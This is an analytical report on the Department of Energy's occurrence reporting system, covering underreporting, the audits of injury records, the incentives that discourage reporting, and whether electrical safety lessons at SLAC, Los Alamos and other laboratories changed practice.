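| The laboratory decides whether to change its practice | **No.** It must consider doing so, but a Level 3 document needs no follow-up report |
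| Workers adopt the change, and it works | **No** |

A laboratory could meet all its obligations if its coordinator read the document, decided that the existing electrical rules were good enough and forwarded it to a few managers. That might be the right decision, but DOE would not know which laboratories had made it or why.

A Level 1 document would require each site to state whether the lesson applied, set dates for any actions and verify that they were complete. Doing this for every loose cable or faulty switch would be a heavy burden, which is a reason to reserve Level 1 documents for the worst problems. Less demanding checks are possible. In 2006 Blowitski told coordinators to record which lessons they had screened, who had received them, what actions had followed, and why they had rejected any lesson or taken no action. A DOE field office could check a few of these records each year,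 although Podonsky (2011) found that few offices sampled contractors' responses in this way.

Some sites have gone further on their own. DOE (2016) described a required-reading program at Hanford, in which a contractor sent lessons and procedure changes to workers across the site. Required reading makes workers more likely to see a lesson, but they may not change how they work.

Blowitski also suggested checking whether sites repeatedly develop the same lesson, which DOE could do from the database alone. If two sites write up the same mistake, the second may never have seen the first site's lesson. When the same site writes it up twice, its staff knew about the problem and the first lesson did not prevent a repeat.

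## Underreporting and how much of it can be shown

Other laboratories cannot learn through ORPS from an event that is never reported to it. Auditors have found several times that DOE's injury records omit cases that should be included. Nobody seems to have measured how many occurrences are missing from ORPS, so any estimate has to rely on the injury audits, a few internal files and what people stand to lose by reporting.

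### Five ways for an event to go missing

| Why the event is missing | Is this underreporting? | Where a reviewer might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed it | Yes, if it met a criterion, though nobody broke a rule | Instrument logs, later inspections |
| Somebody noticed it but told no manager | Yes, if it met a criterion | Clinic records, confidential interviews |
| A manager judged it to be below the threshold | Only if the judgment was wrong | The contractor's internal files |
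| The contractor filed it at too low a level | Only if the lower level kept it out of ORPS | The report itself, in ORPS or a local system |
| The contractor filed it late | Only until the report arrives | The dates in the system |

Unnoticed events are hard to classify as underreporting. Some criteria in DOE O 232.2A covered the "discovery" of a condition, so a counterfeit part in a safety system was not an occurrence until somebody found it. A large leak met a criterion even if nobody saw it, but the contractor broke no reporting rule by not reporting it, because the reporting deadlines began at discovery.

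Assigning an event the wrong level could keep it out of ORPS, because laboratories could hold Informational reports only in their own systems. For example, a manager who filed the discovery of a live circuit as a management concern would have turned a Low report into one that headquarters might never see.

The Department of Energy lists the uses of ORPS as leadership notification, situational awareness, and analysis and prevention. A report that arrives two months late is useless for notification but, unlike a missing report, is nearly as good for analysis as one filed on time.

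### Twenty incidents at Fermilab

Most of a laboratory's incidents can fall below the threshold for reporting to ORPS. *ORPS Performance Analysis*, Fermilab's review of its own incidents in 2004, lists 20 incidents, of which the laboratory reported two. The summary implies that both met DOE's criteria, but the entry for one states that it met none and that Fermilab chose to report it anyway. So Fermilab was required to report only one of the 20.

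The two reported incidents were similar. In March, a technician cleaning out a bubble chamber, an old type of particle detector, cut through a 480-volt wire they believed to be dead. Fermilab classed this as a near miss. In October, a subcontractor drilling through concrete hit a live 480-volt circuit that an earlier check had missed. Neither worker was hurt. The subcontractor had the required protection, which may be why the second incident met no criterion.

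Some of the other 18 decisions are easy to check. A tank leaked about 100 pounds of propane, and the reporting threshold was 1,000. A worker broke two fingers, but the criteria exempted finger fractures. (The local DOE office told the Office of Science about that injury anyway.)

Other cases depended on judgment. An employee unknowingly walked under a 20,000-pound block hanging from a badly seated hook, and the reviewers decided that this was not a near miss because the hook could not slip out unless it failed. They reached their final decision 12 weeks after the event. In September a load shifted and nearly trapped a worker's leg against the mast of a forklift, and the entry records only that the case "does not qualify".

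The last two cases may be underreporting, or Fermilab may well have been right that they fell outside the criteria. The file doesn't contain enough information to tell. Incidents that workers kept to themselves wouldn't appear in it either, and its totals are uncertain. Fermilab gives nine incidents as 39 percent, which fits a total of 23 better than 20.

### What the injury audits found

Injuries are easier to audit than most occurrences because they leave medical and insurance records. DOE applies the recordkeeping rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. A work-related injury is "recordable" if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps the worker from normal duties. Contractors enter these injuries in an OSHA log and in CAIRS, DOE's injury database. CAIRS and ORPS cover different kinds of event, so error rates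 for injuries cannot be used as error rates for ORPS.

The most recent evidence is in the Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Occupational Injury and Illness Recordkeeping and Reporting* (2025). The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is independent of program managers, reviewed 188 cases from four sites between 2022 and 2024. The reviewers read case records and interviewed injured workers.

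| How the site had classified the case | Cases reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Not work-related | 46 | 33 were work-related (72%) |
| Work-related, first aid only | 107 | 19 were recordable (18%) |
| Recordable | 35 | 8 had errors in reporting lost, restricted or transferred work (23%) |

The sample had 35 recorded cases and 19 that should have been recorded but were misclassified as first aid, so at least 35 percent of recordable cases (19 of 54) were missing from the record. The share could be as high as 60 percent if all 33 cases that sites wrongly classified as unrelated to work also needed more than first aid.

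These figures probably overstate the problem across DOE. At two of the four sites, DOE's field office had asked for the independent assessment after the contractor disputed the office's criticisms, so the reviewers were partly looking at sites where they expected problems. The share of misclassified cases ranged from 7 to 67 percent by site. DOE does not explain how the reviewers chose the cases.

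Many of the mistakes look like ignorance of the rules. Staff at one site did not know how to classify injuries in its parking lots, and other sites lacked treatment records from outside clinics. But DOE mentions no case that a site had wrongly entered as recordable. If confusion were the only cause, some errors should have made the sites look more dangerous, unless the reviewers were not looking for errors of that kind.

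At one site, 30 percent of the workers interviewed were hesitant to report injuries because they feared the consequences. DOE does not say how many workers that was. Any injuries they did not report would also be missing from the case files, so the error rates do not include them.

#### The Inspector General's comparisons

Twenty years earlier, auditors had compared CAIRS with contractors' own records. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Department's Reporting of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, issued in May 2004, covers ten contractors from January 2000 to March 2003. The auditors found discrepancies at nine of them. These are some examples:

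| Contractor and year | Measure | Contractor's record | CAIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechtel BWXT Idaho, 2002 | Days away from work | 463 | 166 |
| Bechtel BWXT Idaho, 2002 | Lost workday cases | 38 | 30 |
| Bechtel National (Hanford), 2002 | Days of restricted work | 1,113 | 552 |
| BWXT Y-12 (Oak Ridge), 2002 | Lost workday cases | 39 | 35 |
| BNFL (Oak Ridge), 2002 | Days away from work | 101 | 146 |
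| Westinghouse Savannah River, 2000 | Days of restricted work | 1,035 | 1,155 |

In most of these examples the contractor had recorded more than CAIRS showed, so the information was lost between the contractor's records and the database. DOE was partly responsible. Its Idaho office noticed in April 2003 that a case from the previous year was missing and resubmitted it, but CAIRS did not include the correction until February 2004. The auditors blamed slow corrections and the lack of a standard procedure for reconciling the records. DOE's managers accepted the recommendations but thought the auditors had overstated the effect of the errors.

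These comparisons could not reveal an injury that the contractor had left out of its own log. To look for such omissions, the auditors checked the safety records of CH2M Hill Hanford Group, which managed Hanford's tanks of radioactive waste, against workers' compensation claims. They found that the company had missed eight recordable cases, reporting 149 instead of 157, an error of about 5 percent. CH2M Hill agreed and corrected the records in August 2003.

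DOE Office of River Protection's *Review of Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Injury/Illness Recordkeeping* is more favorable to the same company. The office's team spent four days on the review in March 2004 and found the program adequate with a few exceptions. The two findings can both be right, because CH2M Hill had already fixed the eight cases and a 5 percent error may count as a few exceptions.

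#### The vapor cases at Hanford

In September 2003, 45 reported incidents of workers breathing chemical vapors at Hanford became public. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Selected Issues Pertaining to Vapor Inhalation Allegations* (2004) examines whether the contractors had classified them correctly. Friedman, the Inspector General, presented the results to the Senate in *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (2004). Thirty-five cases appeared to be classified correctly, two should have been classified as recordable, and four duplicated other cases. The auditors could not get enough information on the other four to tell whether the exposure had happened or what it was.

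Among the 37 cases the auditors could judge, the error rate was again about 5 percent. This agrees with the compensation check, but it tests only how contractors classified incidents that were already known.

Friedman's office also ran a criminal investigation into claims that Hanford contractors had falsified injury reports, that the site's medical provider had altered files and that tank workers had covered up high vapor readings. Investigators interviewed more than 70 people and did not substantiate any crime. Witnesses contradicted each other about one of the vapor readings, and no independent evidence supported either side, so the investigators had not shown that the claim of a cover-up was false.

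They did confirm that in 1999 a subcontractor had encouraged an injured employee to come to work and do nothing for five days. The subcontractor had recorded the injury, but the arrangement could have made it look less severe, because an employee who sits idle at the site is not away from work.

### The thinner evidence on occurrences

The Department of Energy's *Quality Analysis of the Computerized Accident/Incident Reporting System* (2009) covers both CAIRS and ORPS but tests them differently. DOE required sites to send new injury cases to CAIRS twice a month. For injuries in 2006 and 2007, sites entered more than half of the cases over 30 days after the injury and 10 percent over 180 days after. Some of these delays were legitimate, because an injury may become recordable only when it gets worse. Even so, DOE called its current injury figures misleading and used past delays to project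 the final rates.

DOE measured how long each of the 1,270 ORPS events from 2008 took to go from categorization to notification, update and final report. Seventy-two were still open in March 2009. The slowest had taken 417 days, counting open cases as closed on the day of the analysis.

These measurements start at categorization, so they would show an event as reported on time even if managers had argued about it for a month before it was categorized, and they would omit any event that nobody categorized.

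GAO's figure of 39 percent for reactor events at Savannah River is the nearest thing to a completeness figure for occurrences, but it predates ORPS. DOE built ORPS partly in response to such reporting failures, so it would be unfair to assume the same rate afterward.

Later reviews of safety at the laboratories did not measure underreporting. Government Executive's *GAO cites 'persistent safety problem' at nuclear weapons labs* (2007) describes a GAO review that found nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses in seven years. GAO blamed staff shortages and poor oversight at the National Nuclear Security Administration. An agency short of staff may well miss unreported events, but a count of known accidents cannot show how many.

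In 2017, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected to the reporting criteria. Owen and Minnema (2017), in *Review of Revised DOE Order 232.2A*, told the Board's technical director that deleting certain reporting requirements raised safety concerns. One deleted requirement covered early signs that a nuclear facility's safety analysis might be inadequate. The Department of Energy (DOE) replied that its nuclear safety regulation required contractors to notify it of these signs, though not through ORPS, and that local procedures would be enough. A researcher searching ORPS would find the same gap that underreporting leaves, although the missing reports would not count as underreporting because no criterion covered them.

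### What people stand to lose by reporting

#### Fees

DOE can tie part of a contractor's pay to its safety record. This rewards contractors for preventing injuries, but also for not recording them, which costs less than prevention.

The clearest example is an October 1993 audit, which the DOE Office of Inspector General summarized in its 2004 report. DOE's Richland office had used unverified accident data from Kaiser Engineers Hanford to evaluate the company for its award fee. Kaiser had not properly reported accidents, injuries and lost workdays, and its safety program was less effective than it had claimed.

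That shows the fee had a flawed basis, but not that anyone intended to cheat. Grist's *U.S. Nuclear Contractors Underreporting Worker Injuries* went further in its account of the 2004 audit, saying that contractors had created a false image of safety "for their own enrichment". But the auditors had found weak quality checks, and some of the discrepancies they identified made contractors look worse.

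DOE may also have trouble correcting a record that it thinks is wrong. In a later inspection, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that United Cleanup Oak Ridge (UCOR), which demolishes and cleans up old nuclear buildings in Tennessee, had refused to change its OSHA log when DOE asked. UCOR argued that DOE could decide how to classify a case in CAIRS but had no authority over the log. If UCOR is right, the same injury could permanently be classified one way in CAIRS and another way in the log.

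#### Penalties

An occurrence report can also expose a contractor to enforcement. The Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Noncompliance Reporting Criteria* lists 16 occurrence criteria, out of 70, that contractors had to screen for violations of the worker safety rule. The list for nuclear safety was longer. A contractor that found a violation might then have to report it to the Noncompliance Tracking System.

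To offset this, DOE's enforcement policy has allowed a smaller penalty when the contractor finds a violation and promptly reports it. How well this works depends on how likely the contractor is to be caught. If reporting halved the penalty, a contractor that cared only about money would report when it thought DOE had more than an even chance of finding out. Such a contractor would clearly report a fire that the whole site saw, but might not report a wrong valve setting that one operator corrected.

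The lists may also have given managers a reason to report near misses as management concerns. Each led to an Informational report, but near misses were on both lists and management concerns were on neither, so a manager might avoid screening an event for violations by calling it a concern. There is no evidence that managers did this, and contractors may have screened concerns under their own procedures. Even so, the possibility is another reason to be careful with the near-miss counts.

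#### Retaliation

Individual workers face a different risk, retaliation, which DOE prohibits in 10 CFR Part 708 to back up its ideal of a just culture. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2026) explains that the regulation protects, among others, contractor employees who refuse work they reasonably fear could cause serious injury, if they first ask the contractor to remove the danger. An employee who suffers retaliation can file a complaint, which goes to an investigator and then to a hearing. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay.

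Bureaucracy Times' *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026) recounts a decision by Christal Key, an administrative law judge of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), in a case that began with a voluntary reporting program at Oak Ridge. In October 2022, a longtime equipment operator at the Oak Ridge landfills and several coworkers met UCOR's chief executive. The operator complained that no water truck was available to keep down dust and questioned the point of filling in safety observation cards when problems went unfixed. The operator promised to keep working safely, but not to keep submitting the voluntary cards if managers did not act.

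Two days later UCOR gave the operator a last-chance warning for refusing to follow safety protocols. The operator had never been disciplined before, and UCOR had not interviewed the operator before issuing the warning. Key ruled that the warning was unlawful because federal labor law protects employees who raise concerns together. The judge also found that UCOR had unlawfully transferred, suspended and fired employees.

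Key issued the decision on 29 October 2026, four years after the warning, but it is not final. The docket for case 10-CA-316919, NLRB's *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC*, shows that the case went to the full Board the same day and was still open in November. Bureaucracy Times notes that the ruling does not establish that UCOR falsified safety records or broke nuclear safety rules. The ruling also does not show that any occurrence went unreported.

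The same company, UCOR, won a similar case, *In the Matter of Jon B. Sharpe*, in which Thompson (2024) denied an employee's retaliation complaint under DOE's own rule. Two cases cannot show how common retaliation is. But coworkers who heard about the 2022 warning had four years to draw their own conclusions before any judge called it unlawful.

### Estimating the events that nobody counted

Comparing two incomplete lists of the same set of events can show roughly how many events are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see what share of a second catch already has marks.

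Suppose ORPS contains 80 reportable events from one site in one year. Reviewers apply DOE's criteria to a second source, such as the logs of the site's clinic and fire department, and identify 60 reportable events, of which 40 are also in ORPS.

1. ORPS contains 40 of the 60 events from the second source, or two thirds.
2. If it contains the same share of all reportable events, then 80 is two thirds of the total, and the total is 120.
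3. The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different events, so about 20 are on neither list.
4. ORPS is therefore missing about 40 events: 20 that the reviewers found and 20 that they did not.

The estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of events on both. In this example, chance alone would give the estimate a range of roughly 105 to 135, and the range would be wider for a smaller site.

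The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Fear can break this assumption. If workers hid another 80 events from both their managers and the clinic, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 120 when the true number was 200. Compensation claims can miss events for the same reason. Government Executive (2018) reported that the Inspector General had found a perception at Hanford that workers could face harassment for filing claims.

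Serious events also tend to appear on every list, which again makes the estimate too low. If the lists cover different kinds of event, few events will match and the estimate will be too high.

The Inspector General's check on CH2M Hill was half of such a study. The total of 157 includes only cases on at least one of the two lists, so the published error of 5 percent is a minimum. Estimating the cases on neither list also requires the number of recordable cases among the compensation claims, which the auditors did not give. If there were 100, the company had recorded 92 percent of them, and the estimated total would be 162. If there were 40, it had recorded 80 percent, and the estimated total would be about 186.

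Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this kind for ORPS, though DOE has some of the material for one. In a separate review of how contractors handle known problems, the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments examined a representative sample of about 400 safety issues per contractor. Reviewers could apply the reporting criteria to a sample like that and look for each qualifying event in ORPS. This would catch events that were wrongly judged to fall below the reporting threshold. DOE would also need medical records or confidential interviews to find events that workers never mentioned.

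### When more reports are good news

A site that starts reporting events it used to miss will look worse on paper. If the site in the example raised its coverage from two thirds to 90 percent with no change in safety, its reports would rise from 80 to 108, or 35 percent. A DOE office that judged or paid the site by its count would be penalizing it for reporting more fully. So managers have a reasonable argument when they defend a rising count as a good sign.

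As with near misses, though, a rise in reports can also mean more danger. Events that are hard to hide, such as deaths, long hospital stays and site emergencies, offer a partial check. If reports of minor events rise while these serious events hold steady for several years, greater openness is the more likely explanation. A single site may have too few serious events for a useful comparison, so it would work better across a whole program office.

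Managers can also raise the number of reports without making workers more candid. After the warning at Oak Ridge, a worker might have handed in safety cards to stay out of trouble and still not mentioned the dust.

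## Whether the reports changed practice

Fuller reporting alone would not have made the laboratories safer, because somebody still had to act on the reports. Electrical accidents are the best case for checking whether anyone did, because DOE counted them for years, ran several campaigns against them and investigated the worst ones in detail.

### What would count as evidence

Strong evidence that reports changed practice would have three parts:

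1. DOE or a contractor found a pattern in the reports.
2. Somebody acted on the pattern, and documents connect the action to it.
3. Fewer such events followed than would otherwise be expected, after adjusting for hours worked.

The third part is the hardest to show. Managers tend to launch campaigns after a bad year, and a better year often follows a bad one even if nobody does anything. A site that closes or cuts its staff will also have fewer accidents without having learned anything.

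None of the evidence on electrical safety meets the whole test. The table ranks it by how much of the test it addresses.

| Evidence | Pattern in the reports | Action connected to it | Fewer events than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' electrical safety project, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Unclear: reports fell by 2008, but shocks did not, and nobody adjusted the counts for hours |
| Los Alamos's electrical safety effort, 2005 to 2011 | Yes | Yes | Investigators described an improvement but gave no figures |
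| DOE's electrical safety campaign, 2004 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it: reports rose in 2005 |
| Repairs at one site after one event | No, a single event | Yes | Not measured |
| Lessons that reached another site | Sometimes | Seldom recorded | Not measured |

### The campaign of 2004

In April 2004 DOE's Deputy Secretary launched an Electrical Safety Campaign. DOE's *Operating Experience and Performance Analysis* attributes the campaign to an "unacceptably high rate of electrical safety events and near misses". The goal was to improve performance significantly by May 2005, but it did not specify how large an improvement would count as significant.

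Beckner (2004), in *The National Nuclear Security Administration Electrical Safety*, told the managers of the weapons sites that DOE had averaged 2.6 electrical occurrences a week in the first 17 weeks of the year, based on occurrence reports. This was slightly more than in 2002 and 2003, when the rate was already too high.

In the Department of Energy's *Electrical Safety Performance Challenges and Goals* (2004), the department's cleanup office, the Office of Environmental Management, looked more closely at its own reports. It had 73 of the department's 133 electrical events in 2002. Most of the 73 came from the routine running of buildings. Only 15 happened during the demolition of old plants, although demolition crews often meet unmarked wiring. The office also looked at 15 electric shocks at its sites between January 2002 and May 2004. None of the victims was an electrician; they worked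 in maintenance, operations and cleaning.

No single report could have shown this, which is why a central database is useful. The analysis suggested that DOE should protect people who did not think of their jobs as electrical work. But the office also noted that sites had blamed "personnel error" for 53 of the 73 events, and concluded that corrective action should focus on getting workers to do the job right. DOE's later guidance on human error warned against that kind of explanation.

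The campaign led to plenty of activity. Beckner gave each weapons contractor 60 days to produce an approved plan based on its own occurrences, with quarterly progress reports due from October. DOE wrote six two-page "Just-In-Time" reports for people about to start electrical work, according to its *Operating Experience* newsletter. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2004) reported that its staff read DOE's occurrence reports every day and passed the electrical ones to the laboratory's electrical safety engineer.

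Some of these efforts made the results harder to measure. Beckner announced that DOE would name the "Best" and "Most Improved" sites in May 2005, which gave sites a reason to report fewer events. Maddox (2004) reported in *Office of Fossil Energy's Response to DOE's Electrical Safety Initiative* that the office's sites were working to improve near-miss reporting, which would tend to raise the number of reported events.

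### SLAC, 80 days after its own warning

The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), a particle physics laboratory in California, did what the campaign asked. In June 2004 its director set up a team to review electrical safety. The team examined 31 permits for work on live equipment from the previous three months and found that 23 did not justify leaving the power on and 19 lacked other required information. SLAC sent the findings to DOE on 23 July. In a September memorandum that also went to SLAC's director, the Department of Energy (2004) warned its science laboratories that it would hold them accountable for the campaign's success.

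On 11 October a subcontractor's electrician tried to install a circuit breaker in a live 480-volt panel at SLAC and set off an arc flash, an explosive discharge of electricity through the air. The flash set the electrician's clothes on fire. Physics Today's *After Serious Accident, SLAC Experiments Remain Shut Down* reports second- and third-degree burns over about half of the electrician's body.

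The Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation, Electrical Arc Injury on October 11, 2004* (2004) explains why the July findings had not helped. Some managers in the maintenance department, which ordered the work, did not know about them. Neither SLAC's management nor DOE's local office treated the recommendations as urgent, and the local office did not tell SLAC to take immediate corrective action. Nobody had applied for a permit for the job. The supervisor who ordered it knew of no reason why the panel had to be live, and the person standing by to help was a laborer with no electrical training.

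SLAC had other warnings. In November 2003, outside reviewers had written that SLAC's procedures did not ensure that only qualified people worked near live parts. DOE safety bulletins had described arc flash accidents and the precautions against them. SLAC had filed 24 occurrence reports since 2002, three of them on electrical events. Across the reports, the investigators found poor planning, weak procedures and a habit of not following them.

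The investigators endorsed SLAC's July plan in full, so the laboratory had diagnosed the problem correctly but had not acted on it. Although eighty days is too short to change how a whole department works, the laboratory could have ordered supervisors in that time to turn the power off unless a senior manager had agreed otherwise.

The July review was also limited because the permits covered only jobs for which somebody had requested one. A department that skipped permits altogether would therefore have looked better in the review than one that filled them in badly.

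Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory included the SLAC findings in the papers for a meeting in January 2005, so the lesson reached another laboratory, but this does not show that anybody there changed a procedure. Similar accidents happened before and after the one at SLAC. The Department of Energy's *Type B Accident Investigation Board Report* (1997) covers an arc blast at Fermilab in October 1997, and the Department of Energy's *Type B Accident Investigation of the Arc Flash at Brookhaven National Laboratory* (2006) covers an arc flash there in April 2006, 18 months after the SLAC accident.

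SLAC had another severe electrical accident in December 2022. A high-voltage electrician touched a live part in 12,470-volt equipment and could not let go until a colleague pulled them away, according to the Department of Energy (2025). The electrician survived with severe injuries to the hands and face. The task and voltage differed from those in 2004, so the earlier lesson might not have prevented this accident.

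### What happened to the counts

The Department of Energy's *June 2010 Electrical Safety Occurrences* (2010) gives the totals for the campaign and the years after it.

| Calendar year | Electrical occurrences | Shocks | Burns | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 149 | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| 2005 | 165 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| 2006 | 166 | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| 2007 | 140 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| 2008 | 113 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009 | 128 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
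| 2010, January to June | 67 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The campaign's deadline passed without visible improvement. Reports rose by 11 percent in 2005, and shocks rose by more than half. Chance could easily explain the first increase and might explain the second. The campaign may also have made people more willing to report mild shocks they would once have ignored. The figures therefore don't show that the campaign made things worse, but they don't support the idea that it worked either.

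Reports fell from 166 in 2006 to 113 in 2008, a drop too large to dismiss as chance, but the number of shocks hardly changed. If electrical work had become a third safer in every respect, shocks should have fallen from 26 to about 18. Sites may have reduced lesser events that seldom led to a shock, such as mistakes in locking out a circuit, or they may have reported fewer of them.

#### The contractors' project

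The contractors' association EFCOG started its own project in January 2006, at DOE's suggestion, and took credit for an improvement. According to *Electrical Safety Improvement Project* (Russo, Umek and Gray, 2007), a group of electrical experts met for two days, looked for common causes behind the reported events and chose seven areas of action. Among other things, the project produced training for workers who were not electricians, qualifications for the experts who oversee electrical safety, and advice on avoiding work on live equipment.

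Russo and colleagues reported that the average monthly number of electrical events across DOE fell by 33 percent during the project. This is hard to reconcile with the annual totals, which were almost identical in 2005 and 2006. If the fall began in May 2006, when the project's chart for the cleanup office first shows a lower average, sites must have had about 18 events a month from January to April and 12 a month for the rest of the year to reach the 2006 total of 166. The 2005 average was just under 14 a month. On these assumptions, the project compared its results with an unusually bad few months, and the improvement on 2005 was only about 14 percent.

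The cleanup office did better. Its events fell from 6.4 a month to 3.6, and it once went seven months without reporting a shock. But the office was also closing some of its sites, and Russo and colleagues did not adjust for hours worked. Russo worked at DOE headquarters and the two coauthors worked for Fluor, a DOE contractor, so they were evaluating a program their own organizations had sponsored.

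Russo and colleagues are more candid about earlier efforts. After two electrical deaths in the late 1980s, DOE sent a team to assess its sites, published a handbook and held yearly workshops. By their account, electrical safety improved substantially until budget cuts in the mid to late 1990s. The handbook then went out of date, and some sites dissolved their electrical safety committees. Russo and colleagues conclude that none of DOE's campaigns over two decades had produced lasting improvement.

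#### An index that allows for severity and hours

The project also developed a better measure. Its electrical severity tool scores each event, and DOE divided the total score by hours worked to produce an index.

The 13 events of June 2010 show why scoring was worth doing, since a simple count treats them all as equal. Five of them scored zero, including one in which workers installed a thermostat controller without formal approval. Cutting through a live 120-volt wire scored 110. A shock that a worker at SLAC received from the case of a test instrument accounted for 1,600 of the month's 2,630 points.

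The index averaged 19.2 from February 2009 to June 2010 and had been improving since November 2009. The index comes closest to meeting the third part of the test, but the series began almost five years after the campaign, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

The same monthly summary also suggests that one problem had lasted. Nine of the 13 events in June 2010 involved workers who were not electricians, and DOE wrote that its electrical events "overwhelmingly" involved such workers. The cleanup office had found the same pattern in its electric shocks six years earlier.

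DOE's contractors held further campaigns. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *May Is Electrical Safety Month at DOE* (2016) traces one in May 2011 to a "sharp increase" in electrical events that began in 2009. The annual totals rose from 113 to 128, which is well within the range of chance. If reports had fallen after that campaign, people could easily have credited it with a decline that would have happened anyway.

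### Los Alamos and the lesson it already had

On the first weekend of May 2015, a crew at Los Alamos was cleaning and testing equipment in a 13,800-volt substation. The whole substation was off on Saturday, but that evening the laboratory turned two of its three sections back on, partly to run vacuum pumps for a particle accelerator. On Sunday a worker opened a cubicle in one of the live sections, which the crew had cleaned the day before, and sprayed cleaning fluid into it. The spray gave the current a path to the metal wall, and the arc flash threw the worker out of the cubicle with severe burns. The accident affected nine employees, two of whom went to hospital.

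The National Nuclear Security Administration and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *TA-53 Arc-Flash Accident Joint Accident Investigation Team (JAIT) Report* (2015) found that either testing each cubicle for voltage before starting work or putting a physical barrier in front of the live cubicles would have prevented the accident. The laboratory's rules required the voltage test, but only some workers did it. Others thought a tag marking the edge of the dead section was enough.

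DOE had circulated a lesson about almost the same mistake six years earlier. In 2009 an electrician at another site had misread visual cues, started work in the wrong switch cabinet and not checked for voltage. DOE's lesson system rated the case red, or urgent, and the lesson called for signs, barriers or an attendant wherever live and dead equipment look alike. In June 2016 DOE cited the laboratory's contractor for eight groups of violations, one of them for failing to apply this lesson.

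The investigators found several reasons why past lessons had not reached the crew:

- Planners reused standard instructions written years earlier for each of the two maintenance jobs. They did not reconsider the hazards when the laboratory combined the jobs, or when it decided five days beforehand to turn some of the power back on.
- The workers and their foreman had no part in the hazard analysis. Some told the investigators afterwards that they had been worried about working near live cubicles, but they had not raised this at the briefing.
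- The laboratory's chief electrical safety officer considered the substation exempt from the rule on look-alike equipment, because the rule excluded installations run by an electrical utility. The investigators thought the exemption might be valid, but found that other DOE sites that used it had put up strong barriers anyway.

The last reason is particularly important for a lessons program, because even a planner who had found the 2009 lesson might have decided that it did not apply.

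Los Alamos also had plenty of its own experience to learn from. In August 2006, a subcontractor's electrician there drove a screw into a 480-volt system and caused an arc flash. The laboratory reported the event and described it in a bulletin (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2006). DOE sent the laboratory's contractor a letter about electrical safety in 2008 and formal notices of violation in 2010 and 2012. Four of the violations in the 2016 notice repeated earlier ones.

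Accident investigators know which lesson to look for, while a planner in 2015 would have had to pick it out from thousands of others, although the urgent rating should have helped. Accident reports are also a biased sample, because they show the lessons that failed to prevent accidents. Investigators would have had no accident to report on if a planner at another site had read the 2009 lesson and prevented one by putting up a barrier.

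An accident also doesn't prove that somebody ignored a report. In October 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration issued a preliminary notice of violation to the company that runs Sandia, after an experiment with tritium gave a small group of workers unplanned radiation doses. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nuclear Agency Issues Preliminary Notice Over Unplanned Radiation Doses to Lab Workers* (2026) links the doses to the laboratory's Z Machine. This case would be evidence against the reporting system only if earlier reports had described the same hazard.

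After the Los Alamos accident, DOE circulated the lesson again. Its January summary of operating experience described the accident (Department of Energy, 2016), and EFCOG made look-alike equipment the theme of its electrical safety month that May.

### Did corrective actions last?

The Los Alamos investigators searched the laboratory's assessments, lessons learned, occurrence reports and enforcement history for signs of the weaknesses behind the 2015 accident. Three of the five sources they used recorded poor hazard analysis, and three recorded changing work conditions. The laboratory had already set up corrective actions, but some were unfinished, and the completed ones had either not lasted or not changed how crews did individual tasks.

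The investigators told Los Alamos to get better at carrying out and verifying its corrective actions, a quarter century after the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board complained about unverified corrective actions. DOE had also raised problems with the laboratory's corrective action process in its performance evaluations for 2013 and 2014.

After the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration demanded improvement in 2004, Los Alamos and the local federal office worked together on electrical safety from 2005 to 2011, and the investigators write that it improved. The agency then cut the staff assigned to the work. By 2015 the local office had about eight Facility Representatives, down from 12 in 2011, and none of them covered non-nuclear facilities such as the substation. The office also had no dedicated electrical safety expert.

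This matches Russo and colleagues' history of the 1990s. In both accounts, electrical safety improved while experts were working on it and slipped after they lost funding or staff, even though reports kept coming in throughout. If these accounts are right, reports helped people decide where to direct their efforts but could not replace those efforts.

The agency cut the contractor's fee for 2015 by $7.2 million. It said the repeated violations would have justified higher civil penalties, but it imposed none because it had already cut the fee. The investigators advised caution about adding more procedures, since the existing ones would have prevented the accident if people had followed them.

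### The rule for recurring occurrences

DOE had a rule designed to catch cases like these. EFCOG's *Categorizing Recurring Events and Conditions* describes how it worked under the 2011 order. At least once a quarter, a contractor had to review at least the previous 12 months for trends and repeated events, including minor events that did not meet any reporting criterion. If it found a recurring problem, it had to file a single report covering all the events, under a special grade called Significance Category R. The report had to analyze the problem, give corrective actions and list any earlier occurrence reports.

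The rule could therefore make a series of events reportable even if none was reportable on its own. It also forced a contractor to admit that its earlier corrections might not have worked.

EFCOG gave its members a worksheet for deciding when to file:

1. Are the events similar, for example in their causes?
2. Is the trend getting worse, or is it steady at an unacceptable level?
3. Do the events point to an unacceptable risk, a wider weakness in a program, or the failure of earlier corrective actions?

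If the answer to all three was yes, the contractor should "consider" filing a report. EFCOG stressed that the decision belonged to management.

SLAC's 23 unjustified permits would have easily met this test. Fermilab's two incidents with live 480-volt wiring in 2004 are a harder case. They were clearly similar, but a manager could reasonably have seen two incidents as either a pattern or a coincidence.

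A site could also meet the duty to look for trends without doing much analysis. SLAC's *Quarterly Performance Analysis for the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS)*, for the year ending in December 2004, is a few paragraphs long. It describes the arc flash and a near miss during lifting, and attributes most of the other events to faulty procedures or to trips and falls "due to human error". It gives no rates and no comparison with earlier years and does not mention the permits.

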